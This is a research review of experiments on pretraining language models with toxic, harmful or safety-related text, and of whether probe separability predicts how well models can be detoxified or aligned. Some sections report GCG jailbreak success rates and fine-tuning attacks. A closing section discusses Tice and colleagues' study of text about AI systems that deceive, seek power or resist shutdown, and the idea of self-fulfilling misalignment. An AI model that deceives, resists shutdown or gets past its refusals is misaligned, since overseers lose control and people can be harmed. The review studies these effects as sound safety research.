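A concept can be highly separable even when it is highly entangled with others. With the directions from the earlier example, a text with toxicity t and medicine m has the activation (t + 0.8m, 0.6m). A probe with weights (1, −4/3) computes t + 0.8m − 0.8m = t, so it recovers toxicity exactly despite the overlap of 0.8. The overlap reduces accuracy only if there is noise, which the larger weights amplify, or if too many other features are active for the probe to cancel them all.

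*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* uses synthetic activations with a known target direction to test what separability scores measure. Each activation mixes the target feature with 20 to 120 others. The spaces have 512 to 5,120 dimensions, with 1, 10 or 100 times as many features as dimensions. The two classes differ only in the average strength of the target feature. For each of 6,000 runs, the study computed a steering vector from 400 pairs and compared the signal-to-noise ratio with properties of the synthetic data.

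The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with feature recovery, the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the true direction. Its correlation was −0.33 with the number of other active features and −0.01 with the maximum overlap between features. Taken at face value, a higher ratio reflects a more accurate estimate of the direction, not a less entangled direction.

However, both the 0.91 and the −0.01 follow largely from the design. Let Δ be the difference in average target strength, T the total variance within the two classes, and n the number of pairs. Averaging leaves noise with a squared length of about T/n, so the steering vector has a squared length of about Δ² + T/n. Dividing by T gives the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), and the share that lies along the true direction is Δ²/(Δ² + T/n). Combining these gives:

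$$\cos^2 \approx 1 - \frac{1}{n \cdot \text{SNR}}$$

With n fixed at 400, a higher ratio almost necessarily means better recovery. The formula does not include overlap because the other features have the same distribution in both classes, so their contributions cancel when the class averages are subtracted.

In real text, other features often won't cancel, so the steering vector also picks up those that are more common in the toxic examples. Collecting more sentences from the same source won't remove them. The synthetic data excludes this contamination but includes plenty of sampling noise, which may matter less in practice because estimating a steering vector takes fairly little data.

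The correlation of −0.01 also doesn't directly test entanglement as Li and colleagues define it, because it uses the largest overlap between any two features, and with thousands of features that pair will rarely include the target feature. The intended maximum overlap ranged only from 0.04 to 0.24, far below the 0.8 in the toy transformer. Some of these values were impossible to achieve, because the Welch bound requires 5,120 features in 512 dimensions to have a maximum overlap of at least 0.042. The actual overlap in those runs was therefore larger than intended.

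The synthetic test therefore doesn't rule out that entanglement affects separability, but it gives no reason to treat a separability score as a measure of entanglement. Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy transformer. In their language models they measured probe accuracy and inferred from it that toxicity became less entangled. Testing that inference would require measuring the angles between the toxicity direction and the directions of other concepts.

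### Frequency and linearity in real models

The best evidence from real language models that frequency affects linearity is about facts. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 24 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they approximated the model's computation with a linear map:

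$$o \approx W s + b$$

Here, s is the activation for the subject at a middle layer, and o is the final activation from which the model predicts the object. They estimated W and b from eight examples per relation. They then used the map to edit the activation for one subject so that the model would give another subject's answer, for example that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. The share of edits that work is the relation's causality score. This score measures the effect of an intervention, so it is closer to steerability than probe accuracy is.

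They also counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the training data. For two OLMo models, they did this at eight points in training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. The correlation between these counts and causality was 0.82, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency alone and 0.59 for object frequency alone. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. Relations above these thresholds were already highly linear at early checkpoints, so training length probably doesn't explain the result.

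Some relations had good linear maps despite falling below the threshold. For a star's constellation, though, OLMo-7B answered correctly 84% of the time with five examples in the prompt, but the causality score was only 44%. These stars and constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average. A model can therefore answer correctly without representing the relation in a form that a linear edit can change. If toxicity works the same way, a base model could identify it well when prompted and still be hard to steer.

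The study is correlational because Merullo and colleagues did not change any frequencies. Common relations may be easier to represent for other reasons, such as having one clear answer per subject. A map from countries to capitals is also more complex than a single direction for toxicity.

If similar thresholds apply to toxicity, adding toxic text is less likely to help much. The clean training set that Li and colleagues used has about 20 billion tokens. Even if only one token in 100,000 were toxic, it would contain about 200,000 toxic tokens. This suggests that a model could pass the threshold without any 4chan posts, although token counts aren't directly comparable to counts of subject–object pairs.

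Linearity can also be used to estimate frequency. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression on OLMo-7B to predict how often an object occurred in the training data from how linear its relation was. When applied to GPT-J, its predictions were within a factor of ten of the true frequency in 65% of cases, compared with 42% for a regression based on the model's answer probabilities and accuracy. Predicting how often subjects and objects appeared together was much harder. If the method also works for toxicity, separability could help estimate how much toxic text a base model was trained on when its developer hasn't published the data.

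## Pretraining experiments with toxic text

Unlike Merullo and colleagues, who compared facts that happened to differ in frequency, Li and colleagues controlled the frequency themselves. They pretrained a series of small language models with different amounts of toxic text, measured how well probes detected toxicity in two of them, and then tried to make the models less toxic. Their study remains the main experimental evidence that pretraining data can make toxicity both more separable and easier to remove.

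### The models

Li and colleagues trained models from scratch using the design of Olmo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters. Every training set contains the same roughly 20 billion tokens of clean text from C4, a collection of web pages filtered to remove low-quality and toxic content. The researchers added posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, in steps of five percentage points from 0% to 25%. They treat these posts as almost entirely toxic. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

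Every model trains on the same amount of clean text, so none can do worse from having seen less of it. But models with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall, from 20.1 billion tokens at 0% 4chan text to 25.7 billion at 25%. C4 is also cleaner than a raw web crawl, so the 0% model represents strict filtering rather than ordinary pretraining data.

Adding 4chan text had little effect on general ability. Average accuracy on eight standard benchmarks was 51% or 52% for every mixture. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% at 20%, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. Guessing gives 25%, so these are weak models, and their MMLU scores had little room to fall. However, when Li and colleagues showed each model four worked examples and asked whether a ToxiGen text was toxic, accuracy rose steadily with the share of 4chan text. This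 fits the earlier finding by Longpre and colleagues that filtering makes models worse at recognizing toxicity.

### Probe accuracy with and without 4chan text

Li and colleagues compared probes only at 0% and 25%. Average accuracy across the attention heads was higher in the 25% model, by 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval, p = 0.0002). The midpoint of that interval is about 17 more correct answers per head on the 1,792 held-out texts. The 25% model also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, which Li and colleagues consider more important than the average because their steering method uses only the best heads.

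The p-value is less informative than it looks because heads in the same model share their training and the test texts, so the 384 accuracies are not independent. The relevant source of chance is the pretraining run, since a new seed produces a model with different heads, and Li and colleagues describe a comparison of only two models. The p-value is also far larger than an ordinary test across 384 heads would give with an interval this narrow. A permutation test with 5,000 shuffles could explain the mismatch, because the lowest p-value it can produce is about 0.0002.

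Some of the probes' success may also come from detecting mentions of minority groups rather than toxicity itself. The tokens closest to the toxicity direction include "Gay" in the clean model and "Jew" and "Jews" in the 25% model. Steering along such a direction could lower the score from Perspective API, which overrates the toxicity of texts that mention minorities, without making the text less hateful.

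### Inference-time intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) developed the steering method in *Inference-Time Intervention* to make models more truthful, and three of them later worked on the toxicity experiment. They had noticed that probes on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, could distinguish true from false answers about 40 points more accurately than the model could produce true ones. They used steering to try to close that gap without retraining.

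The method ranks the attention heads by probe accuracy. In LLaMA-7B the best head reached 83.3%, while many others were no better than chance. The researchers keep only the top heads, to disturb the model as little as possible. For each one they choose a direction, either the probe's weights or the difference of class means, and shift the head's output h along it for every token the model generates:

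$$h' = h + \alpha \sigma \theta$$

Here θ is the direction, scaled to length 1, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α is the steering strength. If σ is 0.5, an α of 8 shifts the activation by 4. This method raised the truthfulness test score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Stronger steering made its answers less helpful.

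To reduce toxicity, Li and colleagues steer the best 30 heads toward harmless text. Their strongest setting moves each head's activations by 12 standard deviations, far beyond their normal range, so we should expect some damage to the model. Here too, the same setting moves activations further in models whose activations vary more along the toxicity direction.

### Steering results

Li and colleagues tested the models on 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the continuations from 0 to 100 with Perspective API. The table gives these scores and the cross-entropy loss for the clean model and the one trained on 10% 4chan text, which they chose because it was the least toxic after steering.

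| Steering | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicity-Prompts, clean | RealToxicity-Prompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak (4) | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium (8) | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong (12) | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

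The model trained with 4chan text is more toxic than the clean model on both tests before steering, and less toxic after steering at every strength. However, medium and strong steering damage it more. Weak steering raises the loss of both models by 0.03, but medium steering raises it by 0.12 in the clean model and 0.23 in the 4chan model, and strong steering raises it by 0.28 and 0.61. If 4chan text makes toxicity less entangled with other concepts, steering should do less damage, so these results count against that idea. They don't refute it, since steering at the same strength may have changed the 4chan model's activations more, but the extra damage does make it unfair to compare the models at equal strength.

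Comparing the models at the same loss is fairer. At each loss in the next table, one model's value is measured and the other's is linearly interpolated between its two nearest measurements.

| Loss | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicity-Prompts, clean | RealToxicity-Prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | 34.5 | 16.3 | 23.8 | 20.1 |
| 2.72 | 28.3 | 13.4 | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| 2.85 | 21.4 | 8.2 | 14.7 | 14.3 |
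| 2.88 | 19.8 | 7.8 | 13.3 | 13.7 |

On ToxiGen, the model with 4chan text does better than the clean model by at least 12 points throughout. On RealToxicityPrompts, it leads by almost 4 points under weak steering, but the lead disappears as steering gets stronger. Comparing the models at the same rise in loss, instead of the same loss, slightly favors the 4chan model. After a rise of 0.23, it scores 14.3, against about 15.5 for the clean model.

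The probes' training data may explain why the two tests disagree. Li and colleagues describe fitting their head probes on ToxiGen and name no other dataset for steering, so the steering directions presumably come from ToxiGen too. If so, only RealToxicityPrompts tests whether the directions work on a different kind of text from the one used to find them. ToxiGen's toxic prompts target 13 demographic groups, and posts from a board known for political hate speech probably resemble those prompts more than they resemble the broader mix in RealToxicityPrompts. Fitting the directions on Jigsaw comments and repeating both tests would show how much of the ToxiGen advantage depends on fitting and testing on similar text.

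The result on RealToxicityPrompts also depends on what counts as better alignment. At a loss of 2.85, steering has removed about 32 points of toxicity from the model trained with 4chan text and about 16 from the clean model. The model trained with 4chan text is much more alignable when judged by the size of this reduction, but the two models are about equal in the toxicity that remains, which is what users would encounter.

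In their lay summary for the conference, Li and colleagues describe models trained with some toxic data as "maintaining their abilities while being safer". This is true of weak steering but not of strong steering, which raises loss on web text from 2.62 to 3.23 and so almost doubles perplexity, from about 14 to 25.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

The results for other alignment methods are better evidence, because they don't depend on probes or on ToxiGen directions. The simplest method puts an instruction before the prompt to be respectful and avoid toxic content. With this instruction, the clean model scored 32.12 on ToxiGen and 31.00 on RealToxicityPrompts, and the model trained with 10% 4chan text scored 29.07 and 24.84. Both had a loss of 2.62. On RealToxicityPrompts, the instruction barely changed the clean model's score, which was 31.15 without it, but lowered the 4chan model's score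 by 21 points.

Li and colleagues also applied SFT and DPO to models whose pretraining data contained up to 20% 4chan text. They used general instruction and preference data, not examples written specifically to reduce toxicity. "RTP" in the table stands for RealToxicityPrompts.

| 4chan text | SFT: ToxiGen | SFT: RTP | SFT: loss | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: RTP | DPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
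| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 2.69 | 33.91 | 19.85 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 2.73 | 26.88 | 13.19 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 2.75 | 29.34 | 15.97 | 2.75 |

After SFT, the 10% model is only slightly less toxic than the clean model, so a developer would gain little by using it. It scores less than 2 points lower on ToxiGen and about 2 points lower on RealToxicityPrompts, with slightly higher loss. Before SFT, it scored 8 and 15 points higher than the clean model on these benchmarks, so SFT reduced its toxicity much more.

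DPO gives the strongest result in the study. It barely changes the clean model, whose ToxiGen score falls from 41.40 to 38.86, but the 10% model's score falls from 49.50 to 27.45 on ToxiGen and from 46.08 to 13.02 on RealToxicityPrompts. Loss rises by 0.11 for both models, so stronger DPO on one of them can't explain the difference. The 5% model also beats the clean one on all three measures. The advantage from toxic data is larger on RealToxicityPrompts than on ToxiGen, the reverse of the steering results, so the similarity between 4chan and ToxiGen can't fully explain it.

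Li and colleagues also compare their approach with two earlier methods that label the pretraining text with its toxicity, so that users can later prompt for harmless text. MEDA adds a numerical score, and INST adds a sentence in plain English. They scored 22.02 and 18.99 on ToxiGen but did less well on RealToxicityPrompts, at 28.32 and 30.09, with losses of 2.71 and 2.73. Weak steering of the 10% model does better on every measure. But the comparison changes both the training data and the alignment method, so it is stronger evidence for the combination than for the 4chan text alone.

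### Why toxicity falls and then rises

Without any treatment, toxicity rises as the share of 4chan text increases from 0% to 20%. With steering, toxicity falls until the share reaches 10%, then rises but stays below the clean model's level. Li and colleagues call this a smile-shaped curve and find it at all three steering strengths. The DPO scores follow a similar curve and are better evidence for it because the loss varies less, from 2.70 to 2.75. After both SFT and DPO, the ToxiGen score is lowest at 15% and the RealToxicityPrompts score is lowest at 10%, but the scores for these two mixtures differ by less than 0.6 points in each case. The minimum is therefore somewhere around 10% to 15%.

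Li and colleagues suggest that toxicity becomes harder to steer when there is too much toxic data. The curve can also arise when toxicity keeps getting easier to steer. Suppose three models start with toxicity scores of 40, 50 and 60, and treatment leaves 90%, 50% and 45% of that toxicity. The final scores are 36, 25 and 27. The third model ends up more toxic than the second because it started with more toxicity and treatment removed only a slightly larger share of it.

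If separability correctly predicted the proportion of toxicity removed, it would rank the third model first, although the second is the safest. To predict final toxicity, a developer would need to combine separability with the base model's output toxicity.

The best proportion may not carry over to larger models either. Li and colleagues say their work gives "a definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data, but they note that their models and datasets are small and advise developers to find the right proportion by experiment. At 10%, their models trained on roughly 2 billion tokens of 4chan text. The OLMo models that Merullo and colleagues studied trained on up to 2 trillion tokens, so if 0.1% of that was toxic, their training data already contained as much toxic text. If the benefit depends on the amount of toxic text and not on its share, adding more to a large training set might not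 help.

### From separability to alignability

Li and colleagues argue that toxic text gives the model a better representation of toxicity, and that this makes toxicity easier to suppress. They are motivated partly by earlier evidence that DPO bypasses the mechanism behind toxic output without removing it. They reason that if the mechanism will survive alignment anyway, it is better for the model to represent toxicity clearly.

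Several results favor this explanation. Prompting, SFT, DPO and steering work in very different ways, yet all four leave the 10% model less toxic than the clean one in nearly every comparison. The effect also changes smoothly across five mixtures after DPO, which would be unlikely if it came from chance in a single training run.

The experiment doesn't show that separability predicts alignability. Li and colleagues varied the amount of 4chan text and found that probe accuracy and alignability both changed, but either could have changed without the other. They measured probe accuracy at 0% and 25% 4chan text, while the detailed steering results are for 0% and 10%, and the SFT and DPO results stop at 20%. The results therefore don't provide a curve of alignability against separability.

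Fitting probes to the other models would take little compute compared with pretraining them, and the results could support the proposal or count against it. If probe accuracy peaks near 10% 4chan text, it would closely match the best final results, which a measure that simply rises with the amount of 4chan text could not do. If it keeps rising to 25%, as accuracy on the prompted detection task does, choosing the model with the most separable toxicity would mean choosing one with worse final results than the model near 10%.

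The share of 4chan text and prompted toxicity detection both rank the model trained with 10% 4chan text above the one trained on clean data. To add information, probe accuracy would have to explain differences that these simpler measures miss, such as those between two models trained on the same data with different seeds.

The extra training text is another possible cause, though probably a weak one. The models with 10% toxic data trained on about 2 billion more tokens than the clean models. But before treatment, the 10% model's loss on web text was slightly higher (2.62 against 2.60), so the extra training did not make it better at predicting ordinary text. Li and colleagues compared models at equal token counts only on MMLU, not on the probe or detoxification tests.

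A more serious problem is that 4chan posts differ from web pages in much more than toxicity, since they are also short, informal and full of slang. A model trained on both may learn two styles of writing, and post-training on polite text may suppress the 4chan style as a whole. This would explain why the 10% model improves so much, but not why it ends up less toxic than a model that never learned the 4chan style. To produce that result, post-training would have to push the model further from 4chan than ordinary web text already is. The contrast between the two sources might make this possible, but the direction of the push would then represent a type of website at least as much as toxicity. Adding 2 billion tokens of harmless forum posts to the clean data would test this explanation, as would adding toxic text from many different sources.

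### Resistance to jailbreaks

Li and colleagues also tested whether pretraining on 4chan text makes steered models harder to attack. They used GCG, which searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply with a harmful request, on 200 requests from AdvBench. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of requests for the clean model and 82% for the 10% model. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 10% model.

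Attacks succeeded 92 times on one steered model and 77 times on the other, a difference that is not statistically significant in a simple test of two proportions (p is about 0.13). Comparing outcomes request by request might give a more sensitive test, but it would need the individual results. Strong steering also raised the 10% model's loss to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model, so some attacks may have failed because the 10% model was less able to write a coherent harmful answer. The result is therefore weak evidence of better resistance to attack.

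### Later work and criticism

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication as of October 2026. Later papers mostly cite the result to support their own findings, or suggest limits to it. Tice and colleagues, for example, describe their findings about AI misbehavior as consistent with it, but did not test toxicity.

One alternative is to keep toxicity out of the model's predictions during training. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) does this with influence functions, which estimate how much individual pieces of training data affect a model's behavior. The paper compares three versions of Pythia-1B, another open model: the base model, one after DPO, and one trained with the new method. On 426 prompts for which the base model's next token was toxic, the logit lens showed the base and DPO models starting to favor toxic tokens around layer 10. In the model trained with the new method, the average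 probability of those tokens stayed at or below 0.004 at every layer. A model can therefore avoid toxic output without building up toxic predictions in its earlier layers. It may still have a concept of toxicity, since the logit lens can miss information that a trained probe would find.

Post-training on safe data doesn't always make a model safer, at least outside language. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports experiments with image generators pretrained on different shares of unsafe images. Further training on only safe images increased the rate of unsafe output for every pretraining mixture. Image generators may behave differently from language models for many reasons, so this is weak evidence about toxic text, but it is a reason not to assume that post-training will correct what a model learned in pretraining.

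*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) questions whether a model needs to see harmful material to recognize it. Models pretrained without medical text were only slightly worse at identifying it than unfiltered models, and the gap shrank as the models grew. In a related test, models with 1.8 billion parameters learned to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones when the filter had removed individual tokens. This was harder for models whose filter had removed whole documents, which also refused ordinary questions.

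According to the paper, a filtered model can recognize medical terms as unfamiliar because it has never seen them, but toxicity is harder to recognize because most of the words in a toxic sentence also occur in harmless ones. If this is right, a probe might separate medical from ordinary text either because the model knows a lot about medicine or because it knows almost nothing, and the probe's accuracy alone would not show which. Since the gap shrinks, 4chan text might also improve toxicity detection less in a larger model, but nobody seems to have tested this.

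In the most detailed response, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge. Removing harmful data made these models safer, which seems to contradict the toxicity result.

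To reconcile the two, O'Brien and colleagues distinguish propensities from knowledge. A model needs no precise information to be toxic or to try to comply with a harmful request, so it can pick up these tendencies from ordinary text, and filtering won't reliably prevent that. Technical facts about pathogens appear in few documents, and a model can't easily work them out without seeing those documents. On this view, exposure to bad data could help with toxicity but not with dangerous knowledge.

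The distinction is plausible, but O'Brien and colleagues present it as speculation, and the toxicity evidence is weaker than their summary suggests. They say Li and colleagues found that filtered models were sometimes less robust to certain prompt-based attacks after safety fine-tuning. But the only such attack Li and colleagues tested was GCG, which they ran on steered models, not fine-tuned ones, and the difference could easily be chance. The DPO results support the distinction better, because post-training removed a propensity more completely from models with more exposure to it.

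## Pretraining experiments with other harmful or safety-related text

Li and colleagues left open whether their 4chan result extends beyond toxicity, which is a matter of style and visible in the words themselves. Pretraining also gives a model knowledge, such as how to culture a pathogen, and dispositions, such as a readiness to deceive its overseers. Three studies from 2026, two of which fitted probes, changed the pretraining data in other ways, by varying when safety-related text enters, removing medical text, or adding text about how AI systems behave.

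### Safety text at different points in pretraining

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic text. Some models trained only on safe text, some trained on a mixture that also covered harmful subjects, and others switched from safe text to the mixture after 20% or 60% of training. For the mixture, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, rewrote harmful web pages to explain why their content is dangerous, and turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses. One version of the mixture also contained harmful text with a warning tag inserted at random at about 5% of token positions.

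All the models then received the same instruction tuning, which included safety examples. A further round of training on school math problems tested whether harmless fine-tuning makes models less safe. The outcome measure was the share of harmful requests a model complied with.

To measure separability, Sam and colleagues fitted a logistic regression probe to 500 safe and 500 unsafe web texts, using the final layer's activation at the last token. AUROC was highest in the models that had the safety mixture from the start. The trend was slight without tags and clearer with them, but the base models all fell within a narrow range, from roughly 0.785 to 0.815. If the probe's scores for the two classes were normally distributed with equal variance, this range would correspond to a rise in d′ from about 1.1 to 1.3 and in the best accuracy from 71% to 74%. These AUROCs are at least low enough for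 differences between models to show. In the forum post *harmfulness directions in olmo*, AUROC on checkpoints of another open model was already near its ceiling, probably because a few words were enough to identify the harmful texts.

The next table shows which start times gave the safest models. SafeBeam is a decoding method that keeps ten candidate continuations and repeatedly drops the half most likely to produce the warning tag next.

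| Test | Safest start times |
|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 20% and 60% |
| After instruction tuning, ordinary sampling | 20% and 60% |
| After further training on math, ordinary sampling | about 20% |
| The same three stages, SafeBeam | 0% |
| GCG attack, ordinary sampling | no clear difference |
| GCG attack, SafeBeam | 20% and 60% |

The models trained on the mixture from the start were the safest only with SafeBeam, and not under a GCG attack, whereas they should have been the safest in every comparison if separability predicted safety. Among base models, separability does correctly identify the least safe one, which never saw the mixture. Sam and colleagues report no correlation between the two measures. Both increase from no safety data to some, but beyond that they no longer rise together.

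The agreement with SafeBeam is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe and SafeBeam come close to measuring the same thing. A model's score for the warning tag is a weighted sum of its rescaled final activation. Pretraining with tags raises that score in harmful text and lowers it in safe text, so it builds a linear harm detector into the layer that Sam and colleagues probed. SafeBeam uses this detector to choose continuations. Starting earlier also made SafeBeam refuse slightly more harmless requests, so part of its advantage may come from refusing more often in general.

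The amount of the mixture varied along with the timing. Starting at 0% means training on 600 billion tokens of it, starting at 20% means 480 billion, and starting at 60% means 240 billion. Ability also varied a little. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2% for the 0% start, 36.7% for 20%, 35.6% for 60% and 36.1% for the model trained without the mixture, which is nearly the same order as their separability. The five seeds behind each AUROC appear to be reruns of the probe, since one pretraining run took 32 GPUs about a week, so there is no estimate of how much separability would change if the same model were pretrained again.

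Even so, this experiment comes closer to testing the prediction claim than the 4chan experiment does, because it has probe scores for more than two base models and uses the same post-training recipe for all of them. It supports the link from data to separability, since models trained on more text about harm showed cleaner separation, although much of that text had been rewritten in a disapproving form. It counts mildly against the proposed link from separability to alignability, because the most separable models weren't the safest under ordinary sampling, but four start times are too few to settle the matter.

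*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a related experiment, also with 1.7-billion-parameter models. At regular intervals, the pretraining text included a short comment assessing the safety of what came before. Here too, the resulting models were better at classifying text as safe or unsafe, and both prompt-based and fine-tuning attacks succeeded much less often against them. But the comments train the model both to recognize harm and to react to it, so either improvement could have occurred without the other.

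### Knowledge a model never learned

If developers can align a model against a harm only after the model has learned about it, removing that knowledge should make refusal harder to teach. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tested this with medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because the models they could afford to train are too weak to be dangerous.

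They compared three filters. Document filtering drops every document that a classifier labels as medical. Loss masking keeps medical tokens in the input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal replaces each medical token with a placeholder. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects far from medicine.

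For the refusal test, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the chat version of each model to refuse health questions from the public in one sentence and to answer ordinary requests normally. On new questions, the model with removal refused medical requests about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary requests notably more often. The model with loss masking refused medical requests slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

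So a model that knows almost nothing about a domain can learn to refuse requests about it better than a model that knows the domain well. This contradicts the idea behind the toxicity result when that idea is extended beyond toxicity.

This result also counts against separability as a predictor, at least in this domain. Probes detect medical text almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, so comparing the largest models by probe accuracy would have shown almost no difference, or a small one in favor of the unfiltered model, even though their refusal behavior differed by a factor of two.

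Results from a finer probe suggest why. The filtered models did clearly worse than the unfiltered one at telling tokens in neurology papers from tokens in papers on infectious disease. If a filtered model recognizes medicine by its unfamiliarity, it can tell medicine from other subjects but can make few distinctions within it. That is enough for a blanket refusal. But a developer who wants a model to explain vaccines and not how to make a virus spread faster needs it to distinguish topics within medicine, which a filtered model may be unable to do. If separability has predictive value for knowledge, probes that separate the harmful and harmless parts of one subject are more likely to provide it than probes on the whole subject, though nobody seems to have tested this.

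Unfamiliarity doesn't obviously explain why document filtering did worse than no filtering. Medical words may still appear in documents that pass the filter, often enough that they aren't unfamiliar to the model but too rarely for it to learn them well. In that case, an incomplete filter could produce the problem that Li and colleagues describe for toxicity, while a thorough one avoids it. The gap might also reflect variation between pretraining runs, since Rathi and Radford repeated the refusal training with three seeds but don't describe repeating the pretraining. The unfiltered model's low refusal rate also suggests that the refusal training was light, and more of it might narrow the gap.

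A failure to refuse also matters less when the model lacks the knowledge to answer correctly, though this does not apply to toxicity. The models with token filtering answered health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, so most of their answers would be wrong.

### Text about misbehaving AI

The study by Tice and colleagues is the closest counterpart to the 4chan experiment for a disposition. Their added documents describe AI systems that deceive, seek power or resist shutdown, and the test asks what the model itself would do in such situations. The reversal in their results came from spreading this text over all of pretraining. They also added it at other times, which makes the result harder to interpret. The next table gives the percentage of questions on which the model chose the misaligned option, before and after identical SFT and DPO. "Throughout" means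 about 5.5 billion tokens spread over all of training. "Midtraining" means about 500 million tokens added during the last 50 billion, a stage with higher-quality data. "At the end" means 500 million tokens added in an extra billion tokens after midtraining. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions.

| Change to the data | Articles, before | Articles, after | Textbooks, before | Textbooks, after |
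|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 35 | 40 | 29 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 31 | 22 | 25 |
| Misbehaving AI, throughout | 51 | 27 | 40 | 19 |
| Misbehaving AI, midtraining | 67 | 45 | 60 | 38 |
| Misbehaving AI, at the end | 74 | 46 | 68 | 39 |
| Well-behaved AI, throughout | 9 | 13 | 6 | 10 |
| Well-behaved AI, midtraining | 6 | 24 | 4 | 22 |
| Well-behaved AI, at the end | 1 | 15 | 1 | 13 |

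The reversal is clearest on the textbook questions. Before post-training, the ordinary model and the model given text about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining both chose the misaligned option 40% of the time, so their output gave no reason to prefer either. After post-training, their rates differed by 10 percentage points. The gap was in the same direction, and larger, with each of the three other system prompts that Tice and colleagues tried.

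When the text about misbehaving AI came late, there was no reversal, and both models finished with scores well above the ordinary model's. Post-training lowered their scores on the article questions by more than 20 points, compared with 10 for the ordinary model, but the late text had raised their starting scores too far for the larger improvement to make up the difference. All three models trained on text about misbehaving AI were more alignable than the ordinary model when judged by the size of the improvement, but only one was when judged by the final score.

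The reversal may also have mundane causes. The two models with late additions share their main pretraining run with the ordinary model, while the one that reversed comes from a separate run, and there is only one run of each kind. The ordinary model also had the strongest bias toward whichever option came first. A model that ignores content scores 50% when results are averaged over both orders, so this bias raises scores that would otherwise be below 50%. For example, a model that picks by position on a fifth of the questions and chooses misalignment on 25% of the rest scores 30% instead of 25%. Tice and colleagues describe the bias as small, so it probably doesn't account for the whole gap. The models also differed in ability, with the one that reversed averaging 46% on seven benchmarks after post-training and the ordinary model averaging 49%.

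Tice and colleagues report no probe results, so their study doesn't test whether separability predicts alignment. It does show how well a base model's own answers predict its behavior after post-training, which is a baseline for judging probes. The study scored 11 base models before and after post-training, including three whose training combined filtering with text about well-behaved AI. The rank correlation between the two scores is 0.82 on the article questions and 0.78 on the textbook questions. For this disposition, a developer could have predicted the models' ranking after post-training fairly well by asking the base models how they would behave. For toxicity, by contrast, the least toxic base model became the most toxic after DPO.

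That success comes almost entirely from telling the groups apart. Among the six models with text about well-behaved AI, the rank correlation is 0.03, and their final scores range from 12% to 24% on the article questions. A developer choosing among promising base models would face this kind of comparison, and a measure of internal states could be useful there. Tice and colleagues have released their models and mention probing as one use for them. Fitting probes to all 11 and comparing the results with the published scores would test the prediction claim with little effort, and with far more variation than in the 4chan experiment.

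### Why the same change in data can have different effects

Each toxic post added to the pretraining data gives the model another example of the kind of text that post-training will later discourage. If O'Brien and colleagues are right that filtering can't reliably prevent tendencies such as toxicity, the extra examples do little harm and may give the model a better representation of what to avoid.

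Pretraining on dangerous knowledge has a much larger downside. A document on pathogen culture gives the model a capability that refusal training can only suppress, and an attacker may find a way to get around the refusals. The benefit is also smaller, because a model can recognize a subject as off limits without understanding it. Filtering therefore makes more sense for this kind of text, except where the developer needs the model to make fine distinctions within the subject.

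Dispositions are more complicated because a document about a deceptive AI describes deception without being an instance of it. Such a document may teach the model what deception looks like, which could help post-training suppress it. It may also teach the model that AI systems deceive, and a model that has learned to play the part of an AI assistant may then deceive too. Tice and colleagues call this second effect self-fulfilling misalignment. Their results may mean that text added late mostly shapes the role the model learns to play, while text spread throughout pretraining also builds the concept. But the model with text throughout was trained on over ten times as much of it as the others, so quantity could matter more than timing. Adding 500 million tokens of this text early and none later would separate the effects of quantity and timing.

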